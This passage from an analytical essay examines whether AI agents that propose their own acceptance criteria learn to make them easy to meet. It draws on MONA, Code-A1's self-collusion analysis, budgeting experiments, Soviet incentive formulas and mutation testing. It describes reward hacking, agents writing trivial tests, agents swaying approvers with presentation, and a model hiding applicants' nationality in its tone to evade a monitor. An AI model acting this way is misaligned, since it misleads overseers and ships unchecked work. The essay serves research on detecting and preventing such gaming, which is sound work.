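$$0.095 + 0.9 \times 0.300 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.490 \approx 0.63,$$

compared with 0.49 for proposing the full list at once. Training an agent on the final score of an exchange like the one behind Anthropic's sprint contracts would give it a reason to open low. A small penalty for each rejected draft would reduce the advantage, and so would a reviewer who becomes warier after seeing a weak first offer.

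Suppose that the trainers reward the proposal only for approval, as MONA does, and ignore whether the later work passes. The expected rewards are then the numbers in the first table, and the full list earns the most with every reviewer. With the careless reviewer, though, it beats the medium list by only one percentage point. This reviewer would usually approve every list in a small group of attempts, so training would have no difference in reward to reinforce. Rewarding only approval removes the reward for easy lists, but it encourages full ones only as far as the reviewer can tell them apart.

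When margins are small, a reviewer's irrelevant preferences can also change which list is best for the agent to propose. The full list will probably be the longest, and people get tired of reading. If its length lowers the careless reviewer's chance of approving it by five points, from 0.98 to 0.93, the medium list becomes the best proposal. Changing the best proposal would take a drop of more than 8 points with the middling reviewer and more than 58 with the strict one. Tidy headings and a confident tone might also raise the careless reviewer's chance of approving an easy list from 0.95 to 0.99, which would make it the best proposal of the three. An agent rewarded for approval therefore has most to gain from presentation when the reviewer is worst at judging content.

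### Looking good to the approver

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval reward, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. They say designers can let the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. Proposed acceptance criteria often come with such an explanation. It is easier for an agent to assure the reviewer that its list "covers the main refund scenarios" than to write criteria that cover them.

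In an online discussion of the paper, a reader imagined training an agent to use a computer by rewarding each action according to how good it looked to a panel of judges. The reader asked whether the agent would simply learn to hack the judges, producing actions that looked good but achieved little. One of the paper's authors replied that the answer depended on the kind of failure, and saw no particular reason to expect a weak agent to hack its judge. The author acknowledged that an overseer would sometimes make mistakes. An inattentive overseer might, for instance, approve a click on the menu link while the agent was booking a restaurant table. But the overseer could see what had happened so far and would presumably approve going back next, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

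That reply is reasonable for restaurant bookings, where the user can undo a bad booking with the next click. Approving criteria is different because later steps treat the approved list as the standard. If the refund list omits the transfer, the evaluator that scores the finished endpoint won't check for it, and the mistake remains until someone checks the work against something other than the list.

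Another participant in the discussion thought a very capable agent might confuse a human rater so thoroughly that the ratings were unrelated to useful work. Even so, this participant argued, it is easier to win undeserved approval for the result of a task lasting weeks than for a single step. This is a better defence of approving criteria, since a list of criteria is much smaller than the work it governs. It supports the claim that gaming is less of a problem in the proposal than in the work, but doesn't establish whether the problem is small enough.

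Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows how an early step can pass a check while setting up a later step that the designers wanted to prevent. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewrite alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model achieved scores that should have been impossible without knowing the nationality, with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the Welsh applicant's finances as sound and questioned the English applicant's.

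The monitor was right to check for mentions of nationality, but the rewrites contained none. Similarly, a reviewer who checks that criteria are specific and measurable could approve a list that omits the requirement that matters. However, the monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide its use of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. Under MONA, which didn't reward the rewrite for the later decision, the model stopped using nationality altogether.

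### People who propose their own targets

Accounting researchers have studied the human version of this problem for decades under the name *participative budgeting*. A subordinate who knows a project's true cost proposes a budget, and a superior decides whether to fund it. *Budgetary slack* is the difference between the budget and the true cost, which the subordinate keeps in the experiments. Researchers usually report slack as a share of the maximum the subordinate could have claimed, so 0% means an honest budget and 100% means the largest budget allowed.

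If both people cared only about money, the outcome would be the one the agenda-setter model predicts. The superior gets nothing from a rejected project, so they would accept any budget that leaves some profit, and the subordinate would ask for nearly everything. Real subordinates ask for less, and experimenters have tried to find out how much of this restraint comes from honesty and how much from fear of rejection.

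Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, varied whether the subordinate or the superior had the final say over the budget. They also varied whether subordinates had to state the project's cost as a fact or only propose a division of the profit, in which case a greedy proposal wasn't a lie. Having to state a fact reduced slack when the subordinate had the final say, but not when the superior did. Rankin and colleagues suggest that when the superior has the power to decide, subordinates treat the budget as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself, rather than as a question of honesty.

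The same experiment still generally found less slack when superiors could reject budgets, according to *An experimental investigation of budget rejection authority placement in three-tier hierarchies* (Wilhelm, 2019). Binghamton University's *Earnest money*, which draws on a summary by Schwartz, likewise reports that the superior's authority gave the firm more control, although employees might resent it. Approval seems to have replaced one restraint with another that worked better overall.

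Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, doubted that honesty disappears when superiors can reject budgets. In their first experiment, 60 students acted as subordinates and 60 as superiors for twenty rounds, with new partners each round. A project brought in 200 experimental dollars and cost between 0 and 200. Only the subordinate knew the cost. Every superior could reject budgets. Only some subordinates had to state the cost as a fact, and only some knew how much money the superior had started with.

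When subordinates didn't know the superior's starting money, they claimed 61% of the available slack if they were only proposing a division of profit, and 41% if they had to state the cost. When they knew it, the figures were 56% and 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Douthit and Stevens think that knowing the other side's pay drew attention to an equal split, which an honest budget would not have produced. So honesty can still affect budgets when a superior can veto them, at least in some conditions. But the veto didn't come close to fully protecting superiors in any condition. They earned between 30 and 49 dollars a round from the projects, when honest budgets would have given them about 100.

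The superiors rejected between 22% and 34% of budgets, usually giving up money to do so. People often do this in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Douthit and Stevens note that responders commonly reject offers below 20%, and that proposers usually offer between 30% and 50%. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model would never reject an offer better than their fallback. A reviewer who is willing to lose something by rejecting an insulting proposal can therefore expect better proposals than the model predicts.

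Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill, in *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting* (2026), compared budgets proposed with and without a manager's power to reject them. None of Douthit and Stevens's conditions had removed that power. They ran one experiment in a laboratory with 147 business students and another online with 168. An employee proposed a budget for a project that brought in 4,000 units of an experimental currency and cost between 2,000 and 4,000. The employee kept any amount by which the budget exceeded the true cost, and the firm's owner got whatever remained of the 4,000 after the budget. A manager knew only whether the true cost was in the lower or upper half of the range. With authority, the manager set a limit without seeing the budget, and the experiment automatically rejected anything above it. Without authority, every budget went through.

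| | No power to reject | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Slack claimed, laboratory | 49% | 35% |
| Owner's return from the project, laboratory | 520 | 370 |
| Slack claimed, online | 51% | 28% |
| Owner's return from the project, online | 506 | 400 |

The power to reject made employees more honest in both experiments and left the owner with less from their projects, because a rejected project earned nothing. Some honest employees must have been at risk too. In the laboratory, managers who knew that the cost was in the lower half set an average limit of 2,718. An employee whose true cost was 2,900 would have lost the project at that limit, even with a perfectly honest budget. A manager who can't see the true cost can't tell this budget from a padded one. (In the online experiment, managers with authority also became more honest about separate budgets of their own, which made up for the owner's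 loss. In the laboratory, they didn't.)

Adding another person who can reject makes both effects stronger. Wilhelm compared three-level firms in which the manager, the head of the firm, both or neither could reject an employee's budget. Employees claimed the least slack when both could reject it, but the firm lost a substantial part of the available profit to rejections. When only one of the two had this power, it made no significant difference which one.

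### Where the comparison with models fails

In these experiments, the power to reject lowered slack but left a good deal of it, which supports a moderate version of the argument. The results don't show how much gaming to expect from an AI agent, partly because the stakes differ. A rejected budget ended the project for that round, while rejecting a list of criteria usually means a few minutes' delay and another draft. An overseer can therefore be much stricter than the managers in the experiments, as long as repeated redrafts don't tire the overseer into approving weak criteria.

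The subordinates had also seen the true cost, so they knew how much slack they were adding and did it deliberately, whereas an agent may not know which requirements it has left out. Slack is also a single number, which a reviewer can restrict with a budget limit. Two lists of criteria can be weak in entirely different places, so a reviewer has no equivalent limit to enforce.

People brought habits of honesty and fairness into the laboratory. The experimenters limited what they could learn by changing their partners every round and paying them for only one randomly chosen round. Even so, Douthit and Stevens found that subordinates claimed less slack in the first five rounds than in the remaining fifteen, mainly because they held back in the first two. Reinforcement learning can run for thousands of rounds against the same reviewer. An agent may start with habits that resemble honesty, but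 if lists of easy criteria keep earning more reward, training will weaken those habits.

However, a deployed agent usually gains nothing from proposing easy criteria, whereas the subordinates gained money whenever they padded a budget. If an agent does propose easy criteria, the cause may be a tendency learned in training, or something unrelated to reward.

### Incentive or inability

Agents may propose weak criteria simply because they are bad at writing them. The agent may not know the user's business, may never have thought about simultaneous requests, or may imitate the thin lists common in software projects. Li and colleagues' freelance tasks showed how much information an agent can lack when it has only the request. If weak lists are ordinary mistakes, the overseer can reduce them by supplying more information or using a better model, and changing how the agent is rewarded would do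 little.

The test-writing experiment in *MONA* gives the closest evidence on whether weak criteria come from incentives or inability. Both agents began with the same abilities, but only the one under ordinary training ended up repeating one trivial test, so inability can't explain the difference. Both agents also wrote wrong expected outputs early in training, which does look like inability. The experiment shows that an incentive can produce weak criteria in a model capable of better ones, but it doesn't show how many of the weak lists that today's agents produce have this cause.

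A direct test would ask one model to draft criteria for the same tasks under two conditions. In one, researchers tell the model that its own work will have to meet the criteria. In the other, they tell it that another agent will do the work and that the result won't affect its own score. The requests, the files it can read and the reviewer should be the same. The other agent should be about as capable, or the model might reasonably write different criteria for a stronger or weaker worker. The researchers would then compare each set of criteria with requirements withheld from the model, or count how many deliberately wrong solutions fail each set.

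If the model leaves out simultaneous requests only when it has to handle them itself, inability is a poor explanation. If it leaves them out whether or not it has to handle them, it may have overlooked them. To check this, the researchers could show the model its own list, present it as someone else's and ask what is missing. If the model immediately names simultaneous requests, it was able to identify them but didn't include them when drafting.

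Even if the model wrote equally weak lists in both conditions, training could still be the cause. If the model only drafted criteria for itself during training, it may have learned to write short, easy lists for everyone, and a habit created by an incentive would then appear in both conditions. To detect this, researchers would need to run the same comparison on a copy of the model saved before training. If that copy wrote stronger lists for itself and for others, then training made the model worse at the task, and giving the trained model more information would not be enough to fix it.

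## The case for changing who writes the criteria or what they are rewarded for

An agent that gets more reward for proposing easy criteria keeps that incentive however good the reviewer is, and the reviewer has to be stricter as tasks get harder. Anyone who expects agents to take on harder work may conclude that reviewers won't be able to be strict enough and that developers should change the incentive. Developers could have someone who won't do the work draft the criteria, or they could let the worker draft them and reward more ambitious proposals. Training on approval alone, as in *MONA*, also changes the incentive, but it can't favour demanding criteria that the overseer doesn't recognise as demanding.

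### Self-collusion

Most research on separate authorship concerns tests for short programs, where each test is a criterion a computer can check. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger called *self-collusion*. If one model writes both a program and its tests, and can see the program while writing the tests, it can earn easy reward by writing trivial tests.

Penalising weak tests may not prevent this. Suppose that training credits one model with the results of both jobs. The program earns $p$, the share of the tests that it passes. The tests earn a mixture of validity and difficulty, $wV + (1-w)(1-p)$, where $V$ is the share of tests that are valid and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The total is

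$$p + wV + (1-w)(1-p) = (1-w) + wV + wp .$$

The model's total reward rises with $p$ whenever $w$ is above zero, because it loses some reward for writing easy tests but gains more from passing them. If a separate model writes the tests and earns only the part of the reward that falls as $p$ rises, it has a reason to look for faults.

Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that this danger exists but don't measure it, because the single-model system in their experiments couldn't see its own code when it wrote tests. In the test-writing experiment in *MONA*, a model learned to write trivial tests for itself. It wrote them before any code existed, so hiding the code is not enough if the reward for the code also counts as reward for writing the tests.

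### Two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 gives the two jobs to separate language models, a Code LLM and a Test LLM. For each programming problem, the Code LLM writes eight candidate functions. The Test LLM reads the problem and one candidate, then writes sets of five tests, each with an input and an expected output. A program runs every test on a known correct solution, discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier test, and corrects any wrong expected outputs. It then runs the candidate on the remaining tests.

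The Code LLM earns more for passing more tests. The Test LLM's reward is

$$R_T = wV + (1-w)D ,$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that were valid as written and $D$ measures their difficulty. Early in training, $D$ is simply the share of tests that the candidate fails. With $w$ at 0.5, five valid tests that the candidate passes earn 0.5, while five valid tests of which it fails three earn 0.8.

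A weak Test LLM could still mislead the Code LLM with easy tests, and the Code LLM could fix one fault while bringing back an old one. To prevent this, Code-A1 keeps a *Mistake Book*, which stores the tests that earlier candidates failed on each problem. A counter goes up when a candidate fails a stored test and down when one passes it, and the test leaves the book when the counter reaches zero. Once a problem has stored tests, the Code LLM earns the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests. The difficulty score becomes

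$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1\right),$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the candidate's pass rates on the old and new tests. New tests therefore score above one half only if they are harder than the old ones.

That comparison probably affects the Test LLM less than it appears to. Training compares sets of tests for the same candidate, and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the same for all of them, so it can't make one set look better than another. The book matters mainly for the code, as the results below support.

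### Results against golden tests and self-play

Wang, Yan and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 9,688 hard problems. They compared Code-A1 with two other training methods. One uses *golden tests*, the fixed, human-annotated tests for each problem. The other is *self-play*, in which one model writes both code and tests but sees only the problem when it writes the tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions on three public collections of problems.

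| Model size | Before training | Golden tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every model size, but its lead over self-play was only 1.1 points at 1.5B, 1.5 at 3B and 0.3 at 7B. Each score is an average over 32 answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

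The results for the tests themselves are mixed. Wang, Yan and colleagues score them by multiplying the share that are valid by the share of deliberately wrong programs they reject. Code-A1 narrowly beat self-play on this score at all three model sizes, with 19.74 against 19.52 at 7B. Self-play's tests rejected more of the wrong programs at each size (55.57% against 53.14% at 7B), so Code-A1's lead came from having more valid tests.

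At the 1.5B size, removing the Mistake Book from Code-A1 lowered the average code score from 56.95 to 55.78 but barely changed the test score, which went from 7.14 to 6.99. Setting $w$ to 1, so that only validity counted, led to trivial tests. Setting it to 0 made training unstable and cut the test score to 3.94, since the Test LLM was no longer rewarded for predicting the right outputs.

The change most relevant to acceptance criteria was to stop showing the Test LLM the candidate program, which lowered the average to 55.00, below self-play's 55.88. The gain came from reading the code, which separation made safe; having a separate author brought no measurable gain by itself. But whoever writes acceptance criteria has to do so before there is any code to read.

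However, finding some of the faults that the Test LLM learned to catch doesn't require seeing the code. In one problem, the program must return every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The Code LLM's solution returned the same three numbers more than once when the list contained repeats. The golden tests missed this fault, but after training, the Test LLM wrote the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposes it. The problem statement explicitly forbids duplicate answers, so a careful author could have written that test from the statement alone.

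### The need for a known correct solution

Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Code-A1 needs a correct solution to every training problem. Without one, the Test LLM could earn its difficulty reward by writing incorrect tests. For example, every correct ascending sort would fail a test that expects 3, 1, 2 to become 3, 2, 1. Someone who asks an agent for a refund endpoint doesn't have a correct one to check the tests against. The researchers suggest that agreement among several generated programs might replace the correct solution, but the programs could all make the same mistake.

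Related systems protect the tests differently, but they also rely on something outside the models. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which also trains separate models. UTRL rewards the test writer for the share of faulty programs that fail at least one valid test, so if four of six fail, the reward is 4/6. This suits acceptance criteria better than counting failed tests, because finished work has to meet every criterion, so one good criterion is enough to reject a bad solution. A second reward, for validity, is the number of valid tests divided by the number written or a set minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum is ten, a single trivial but valid test earns 0.1 instead of 1. UTRL still uses a known correct program to decide which tests are valid.

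Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to write both code and tests. In their system, CURE, the code earns reward only from tests that came with the problem, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests. A generated test earns reward for each wrong program it rejects, provided it accepts all the correct ones. If it rejects a correct program, it loses reward for each wrong program it accepts. The researchers warn that rewarding a test simply for accepting all correct programs would produce trivial tests. CURE shows that the same model can do the work and write criteria, as long as its own criteria don't determine its reward for the work. For open-ended work, someone would have to write a separate check and hold it back from the model.

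*ACE* (2026) also has one model alternate between solving problems and attacking the solutions. When attacking, the model writes inputs without expected outputs, so it can't declare a wrong answer correct. The training still includes tests with known answers. Criteria for a refund endpoint can't leave out the expected result, because their purpose is to state it.

### Criteria that demand too much

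An author who is rewarded when solutions fail benefits from a small set $C$ of accepted solutions, even if it excludes good ones, whereas an agent that sets its own standard benefits from a large set. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting test that requires one particular order among equal items. If nobody asked for that order, the test rejects a valid program. A criterion that every refund must finish within a millisecond would also exclude good solutions, and the agent might spend hours trying to meet it.

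This bias may still be easier for a reviewer to correct, because with an adversarial author the reviewer mainly has to strike out excessive demands, which are visible in the list, rather than notice what is missing. That seems to be the best argument for using such an author on tasks without a known solution, although Code-A1 didn't test it.

### What the author knows

A separate author may know less about the task than the worker. An agent that has read the code may have found two conflicting ways of splitting results into pages, or a table where the program records every payment. Another model could read the same files at extra cost. If it relies on the worker's summary instead, it may repeat the worker's misunderstandings. Liang and colleagues make a similar point that even if a test writer never sees the faulty code, a description that a model generates from it still derives from that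 code.

Criteria can also be better when their writer hasn't seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write solutions to public programming problems. For each problem, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, and they dropped the problem if that solution failed more than half of the tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote independently of the code caught 25%.

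The result seems to conflict with Code-A1, where seeing the code helped. However, Code-A1 told the Test LLM that the code was buggy and used the correct solution to repair any wrong expected outputs. The models in the other experiment had to work out the expected outputs themselves, so they risked copying the program's mistakes into the tests. This suggests that seeing the code helps an author choose what to test but can mislead them about the right answer, which favours settling the criteria before work begins.

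But even the independent tests missed three quarters of these faults. Similarly, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the model had an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the faults. Removing a bad incentive won't help an author who lacks the skill to write good criteria.

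### Shared blind spots

Code-A1 starts its Code LLM and Test LLM from the same trained model, so they begin with the same gaps in knowledge. If neither has learned that two refund requests may arrive together, giving them opposed rewards won't supply that knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

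Choosing an author from a different company should therefore reduce the overlap, but much of it would remain. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so the most capable author available may share many blind spots with the most capable worker.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by three companies' models (GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model). Over 568 questions, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both studies used questions with definite answers. Two models that pick the same wrong option might not omit the same requirement, and these figures don't show how often they would.

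### Paying for an ambitious target

Developers could instead let the worker keep writing the criteria and reward it for setting itself a demanding standard. Soviet planners tried something like this with factories. Managers knew more than the planners about what their factories could produce, and had a reason to understate it to get a low target, just as the subordinates in the budgeting experiments built in slack. A reform that began in 1971 introduced a new bonus formula, which Weitzman (1976) analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

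The planners first announce a tentative target $\bar{y}$ and a tentative bonus $\bar{B}$. The manager then proposes a target $\hat{y}$, which may be higher or lower. The factory eventually produces $y$, and the bonus is

$$B = \bar{B} + \beta(\hat{y}-\bar{y}) + \begin{cases} \alpha(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ -\gamma(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} . \end{cases}$$

The rate $\beta$ applies to the target the manager proposes, $\alpha$ to output above that target, and $\gamma$ to any shortfall. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount on later rewards in *MONA*.) Weitzman shows that the scheme works as intended if $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$.

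Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 3, the factory can produce exactly 10 units, and the tentative target and bonus are both zero.

| Proposed target | Pay for the target | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | +4 for 4 extra units | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | none | 20 |
| 14 | 28 | −12 for 4 missing units | 16 |

The manager does best by promising exactly what the factory will produce. The manager earns 2 for each unit produced if it was promised and 1 if it wasn't, so concealing a unit loses 1. Promising a unit that the factory can't produce earns 2 and then loses 3, for a net loss of 1.

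If the manager is unsure what the factory can produce, the best target is the one whose probability of being met is

$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha} .$$

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, this probability is one half, so the manager proposes the middle of the range of likely outputs. If the planners raise the penalty $\gamma$ to 5, the probability becomes three quarters and the manager proposes a safer target. A manager who dislikes risk will aim lower still. Weitzman recommends setting $\beta$ in proportion to the value to the planners of a unit they can count on, $\alpha$ to the value of an unexpected unit, and $\gamma$ to the cost of a shortfall. He thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice, and mentioned reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it.

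### The ratchet effect

The formula encourages honesty within a single year. But if the planners use this year's result to set next year's target, they create a *ratchet effect*, in which a manager whose factory does well can expect a harder target.

In the example, suppose that next year's tentative target equals this year's output and the tentative bonus stays at zero. A manager who proposes exactly what the factory will produce earns $2y_1$ in the first year and $2(y_2 - y_1)$ in the second. The total is $2y_2$, which doesn't depend on the first year's output. If the factory produces 10 units in the second year, the manager earns 20 over the two years whether it produced 10 or 6 in the first. If producing more takes any effort, the manager therefore has a reason to produce less in the first year.

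The Soviet reform tried to limit this by setting the rates and tentative targets at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman didn't know whether the planners would keep to them, and his calculations left out the effects of multiple periods. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse these effects with a two-period model in which past performance changes later targets. Grigoriadis states in economics lecture slides that the scheme didn't work in practice because of the ratchet effect. That explanation fits the theory, but the slides are weak evidence about what happened in Soviet factories.

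An AI agent would face a ratchet if its overseer used the quality of each finished feature to set the minimum standard for the next. The agent would learn to hold back only if its training counted rewards across several features. If training rewarded each feature separately, the agent would have no reason to do worse now to get an easier standard later. MONA removes an agent's reason to write easy tests in the same way.

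### Why acceptance criteria don't fit the formula

Weitzman's formula could work for a criterion that is a single number, such as how many refund requests the endpoint can handle per second. The agent would propose a number and the overseer would measure the result. But a factory manager chooses only how many tonnes to promise, while an agent that proposes a whole list of criteria also chooses what to measure.

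Lists of criteria have no common scale of difficulty. A list that keeps all of another list's requirements and adds one is at least as demanding. But one refund list might require the card processor to confirm the transfer, while another requires a single refund when two identical requests arrive together. Neither list includes the other, and there is no obvious way to measure how much harder one is. Counting the criteria would be easy to game. The agent could split criterion A into separate lines for the status code, the presence of a refund id and its format, which would lengthen the list from three lines to five without ruling out a refund that moves no money.

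Trainers could instead set a different reward for passing each kind of list. With the previous section's careless reviewer, the easy list was worth 0.903 to the agent and the full one only 0.490. If passing the full list earned 1.9 and passing either of the others earned 1, the full list would be worth about 0.93, and the agent would do best to propose it. But the trainers would first have to recognise which list was full, which the careless reviewer can't do.

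An omission is even harder to penalize through a reward formula than a low target, because it doesn't appear as a low number. When a manager proposes 6 and the factory produces 10, the planners can see the four extra units. But when an agent leaves the transfer out of the refund criteria, the finished endpoint can meet every criterion, and the score won't show that the standard was low. Weitzman avoided the same kind of problem in factories by assuming that the mix of products stayed fixed, so managers couldn't meet their targets by making something different. Snowberger allowed for several objectives, but a formula can reward an objective only after somebody has specified it.

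## The case for testing proposed criteria against wrong solutions

A missing requirement doesn't show in the agent's score, but it changes which solutions the list of criteria accepts. Before approving a list, an overseer could collect some deliberately wrong solutions, called *mutants*, and measure the share that the list rejects, called its *rejection rate*. The idea comes from *mutation testing*, in which programmers make small changes to a working program, such as turning "less than" into "at most", to check that its tests then fail.

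### Five wrong refunds and a sixth

Suppose a tester writes five refund endpoints, each correct except for one fault. The first moves no money and writes no ledger entry. The second refunds more than the merchant captured, the third refunds the payment again when the client retries, the fourth lets any user refund any payment, and the fifth leaves the payment's status unchanged. The agent's original criteria, A to C, reject only the fifth, because B requires the payment's status to be "refunded" after a full refund.

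The four endpoints that pass suggest what to add:

- **D.** A repeated request leaves exactly one ledger entry of that amount.
- **E.** The endpoint refuses a refund above the remaining balance.
- **F.** The endpoint refuses a caller who does not own the payment.

| Criteria | Mutants newly rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | Status unchanged | 1 of 5 |
| A to D | No money moved, paid twice | 3 of 5 |
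| A to E | Refund too large | 4 of 5 |
| A to F | Any user can refund | 5 of 5 |

The list still accepts wrong solutions. A sixth endpoint refunds 50 dollars on a payment of 50 euros and meets every criterion, because D checks only the amount and no criterion covers the currency. An endpoint that writes the ledger entry but never contacts the card processor also passes, although its fault is nearly the same as the first mutant's. Criterion D rejected the first mutant only because the tester had left out the ledger entry as well as the payment.

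In the notation used earlier, $I$ is the set of good solutions and $C$ the set that meets the criteria. If $M$ is the set of mutants, all of them outside $I$, the rejection rate is

$$R = \frac{|M \setminus C|}{|M|} .$$

A complete list of criteria always has $R = 1$, since it accepts no bad solution. But a list with $R = 1$ may still be incomplete, because $M$ contains only the bad solutions that somebody thought of. A list that no solution could meet also has $R = 1$, so the tester also needs to check that the criteria accept at least one good endpoint.

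### Scoring specifications by the mutants they reject

Researchers have developed this method furthest for formal specifications, where a verifier can decide whether a program meets the criteria. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs for which a model must write specifications. A tool plants small faults in each program to create faulty versions, called mutants. A specification's *completeness rate* is the share of these mutants that fail verification against it.

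Annotators labelled 20 model-written specifications to check the measure against human judgement. They called eight complete and twelve incomplete, and picked the more complete one from each of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve. Their judgements agreed substantially with the completeness rate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rate averaged 0.91 for the complete specifications and 0.77 for the incomplete ones, so specifications that people considered incomplete still typically rejected about 77% of wrong solutions.

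The rate also covers only specifications that the original program satisfies. CodeLlama-34B, an open model from Meta, averaged 100%, but only one of its 700 specifications (0.1%) had passed the verifier. GPT-4o averaged 80.4%, and 11.2% of its specifications had passed.

Misu and colleagues show how such a score can mislead. They applied FormalBench's completeness rate to the function that swaps the case of letters, using 33 mutants:

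| Specification | Completeness rate |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| Weak (allows "a" to become "Q") | 0.36 |
| Exact for every input | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but an empty specification excludes nothing and should score zero. It got 0.09 because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in some of the mutated code, and the completeness rate counts any failed verification as a rejection. The exact specification scored below 1 because two mutants behaved exactly like the original and had no fault to reject. Across 55 specifications, only 27% of the counted rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out what the mutant did. The rest were timeouts and other verification failures.

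Spec-Harness, the alternative from Misu and colleagues, tests a specification without mutating the program. It pairs a real input with a wrong output, such as a number that is one too high, and counts a rejection only if the verifier proves that the specification forbids the pair. An empty postcondition therefore scores 0. Spec-Harness also checks whether the specification accepts the right outputs. Of 14,934 specifications that had passed a verifier, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs, but only 35.6% also rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

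Houdini, an older tool that builds specifications from templates, shows why the good outputs and valid inputs matter. The verifier accepted its results for 94% of one collection, but only 2% of its specifications met both thresholds. Most had contradictory preconditions that excluded every valid input, so they placed no constraint on what the program did in practice.

The completeness rate, which is based on a crude count of failed mutants, matched human judgement better than the more careful Spec-Harness. On the 55 specifications that both methods could score, its correlation with two raters' judgement of completeness was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for Spec-Harness. The crude count may be good enough for ranking lists of criteria, but it is a worse guide to repairing them. When Misu and colleagues removed the faulty precondition from the case-swapping specification, its completeness rate rose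 only from 0.36 to 0.39.

### Correct lists that accept wrong work

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested how often models write specifications that are both correct and complete, using 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original function satisfied it throughout the developers' own tests. It counted as complete if it also rejected every mutant, meaning every altered version of the function. Each function had about two dozen mutants. A program made some by fixed rules, such as replacing a return value with nothing, and GPT-4o mini made others by rewriting a single condition, loop or call. Zhang and Zhai kept only mutants that failed the developers' tests, so harmless changes didn't count as faults.

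| | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often than those of the three other models, so someone who checked only for correctness would prefer them. But two thirds of Claude's correct specifications accepted at least one mutant, and the share was even higher for the other models.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct specification from GPT-5 or Claude had accepted a mutant. In 78% of them, the specification did not constrain the returned value enough. For a function that computed the distance between two vectors, Claude required the result to be a decimal number, not negative, and zero exactly when the vectors were equal. A mutant that started its running total at one instead of zero met these conditions and returned the wrong distance. Refund criterion A has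 the same weakness, because it requires a refund id but not a refund.

An agent that proposes criteria before it starts work has no finished code to consult, which seems to make its criteria less likely to be complete. When GPT-5 was given only a function's description and the outline of the surrounding file, 17.7% of its specifications were complete, compared with 29.8% when it was also given the function's code.

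Testing against too few mutants can easily make a list of criteria look better than it is. With a random tenth of the mutants, GPT-5's share of complete specifications appeared to be 33.1% instead of 25.5%. Beyond about 80% of the mutants, adding more made little difference. Removing a random half of the model-written mutants changed GPT-5's figure by only one percentage point.

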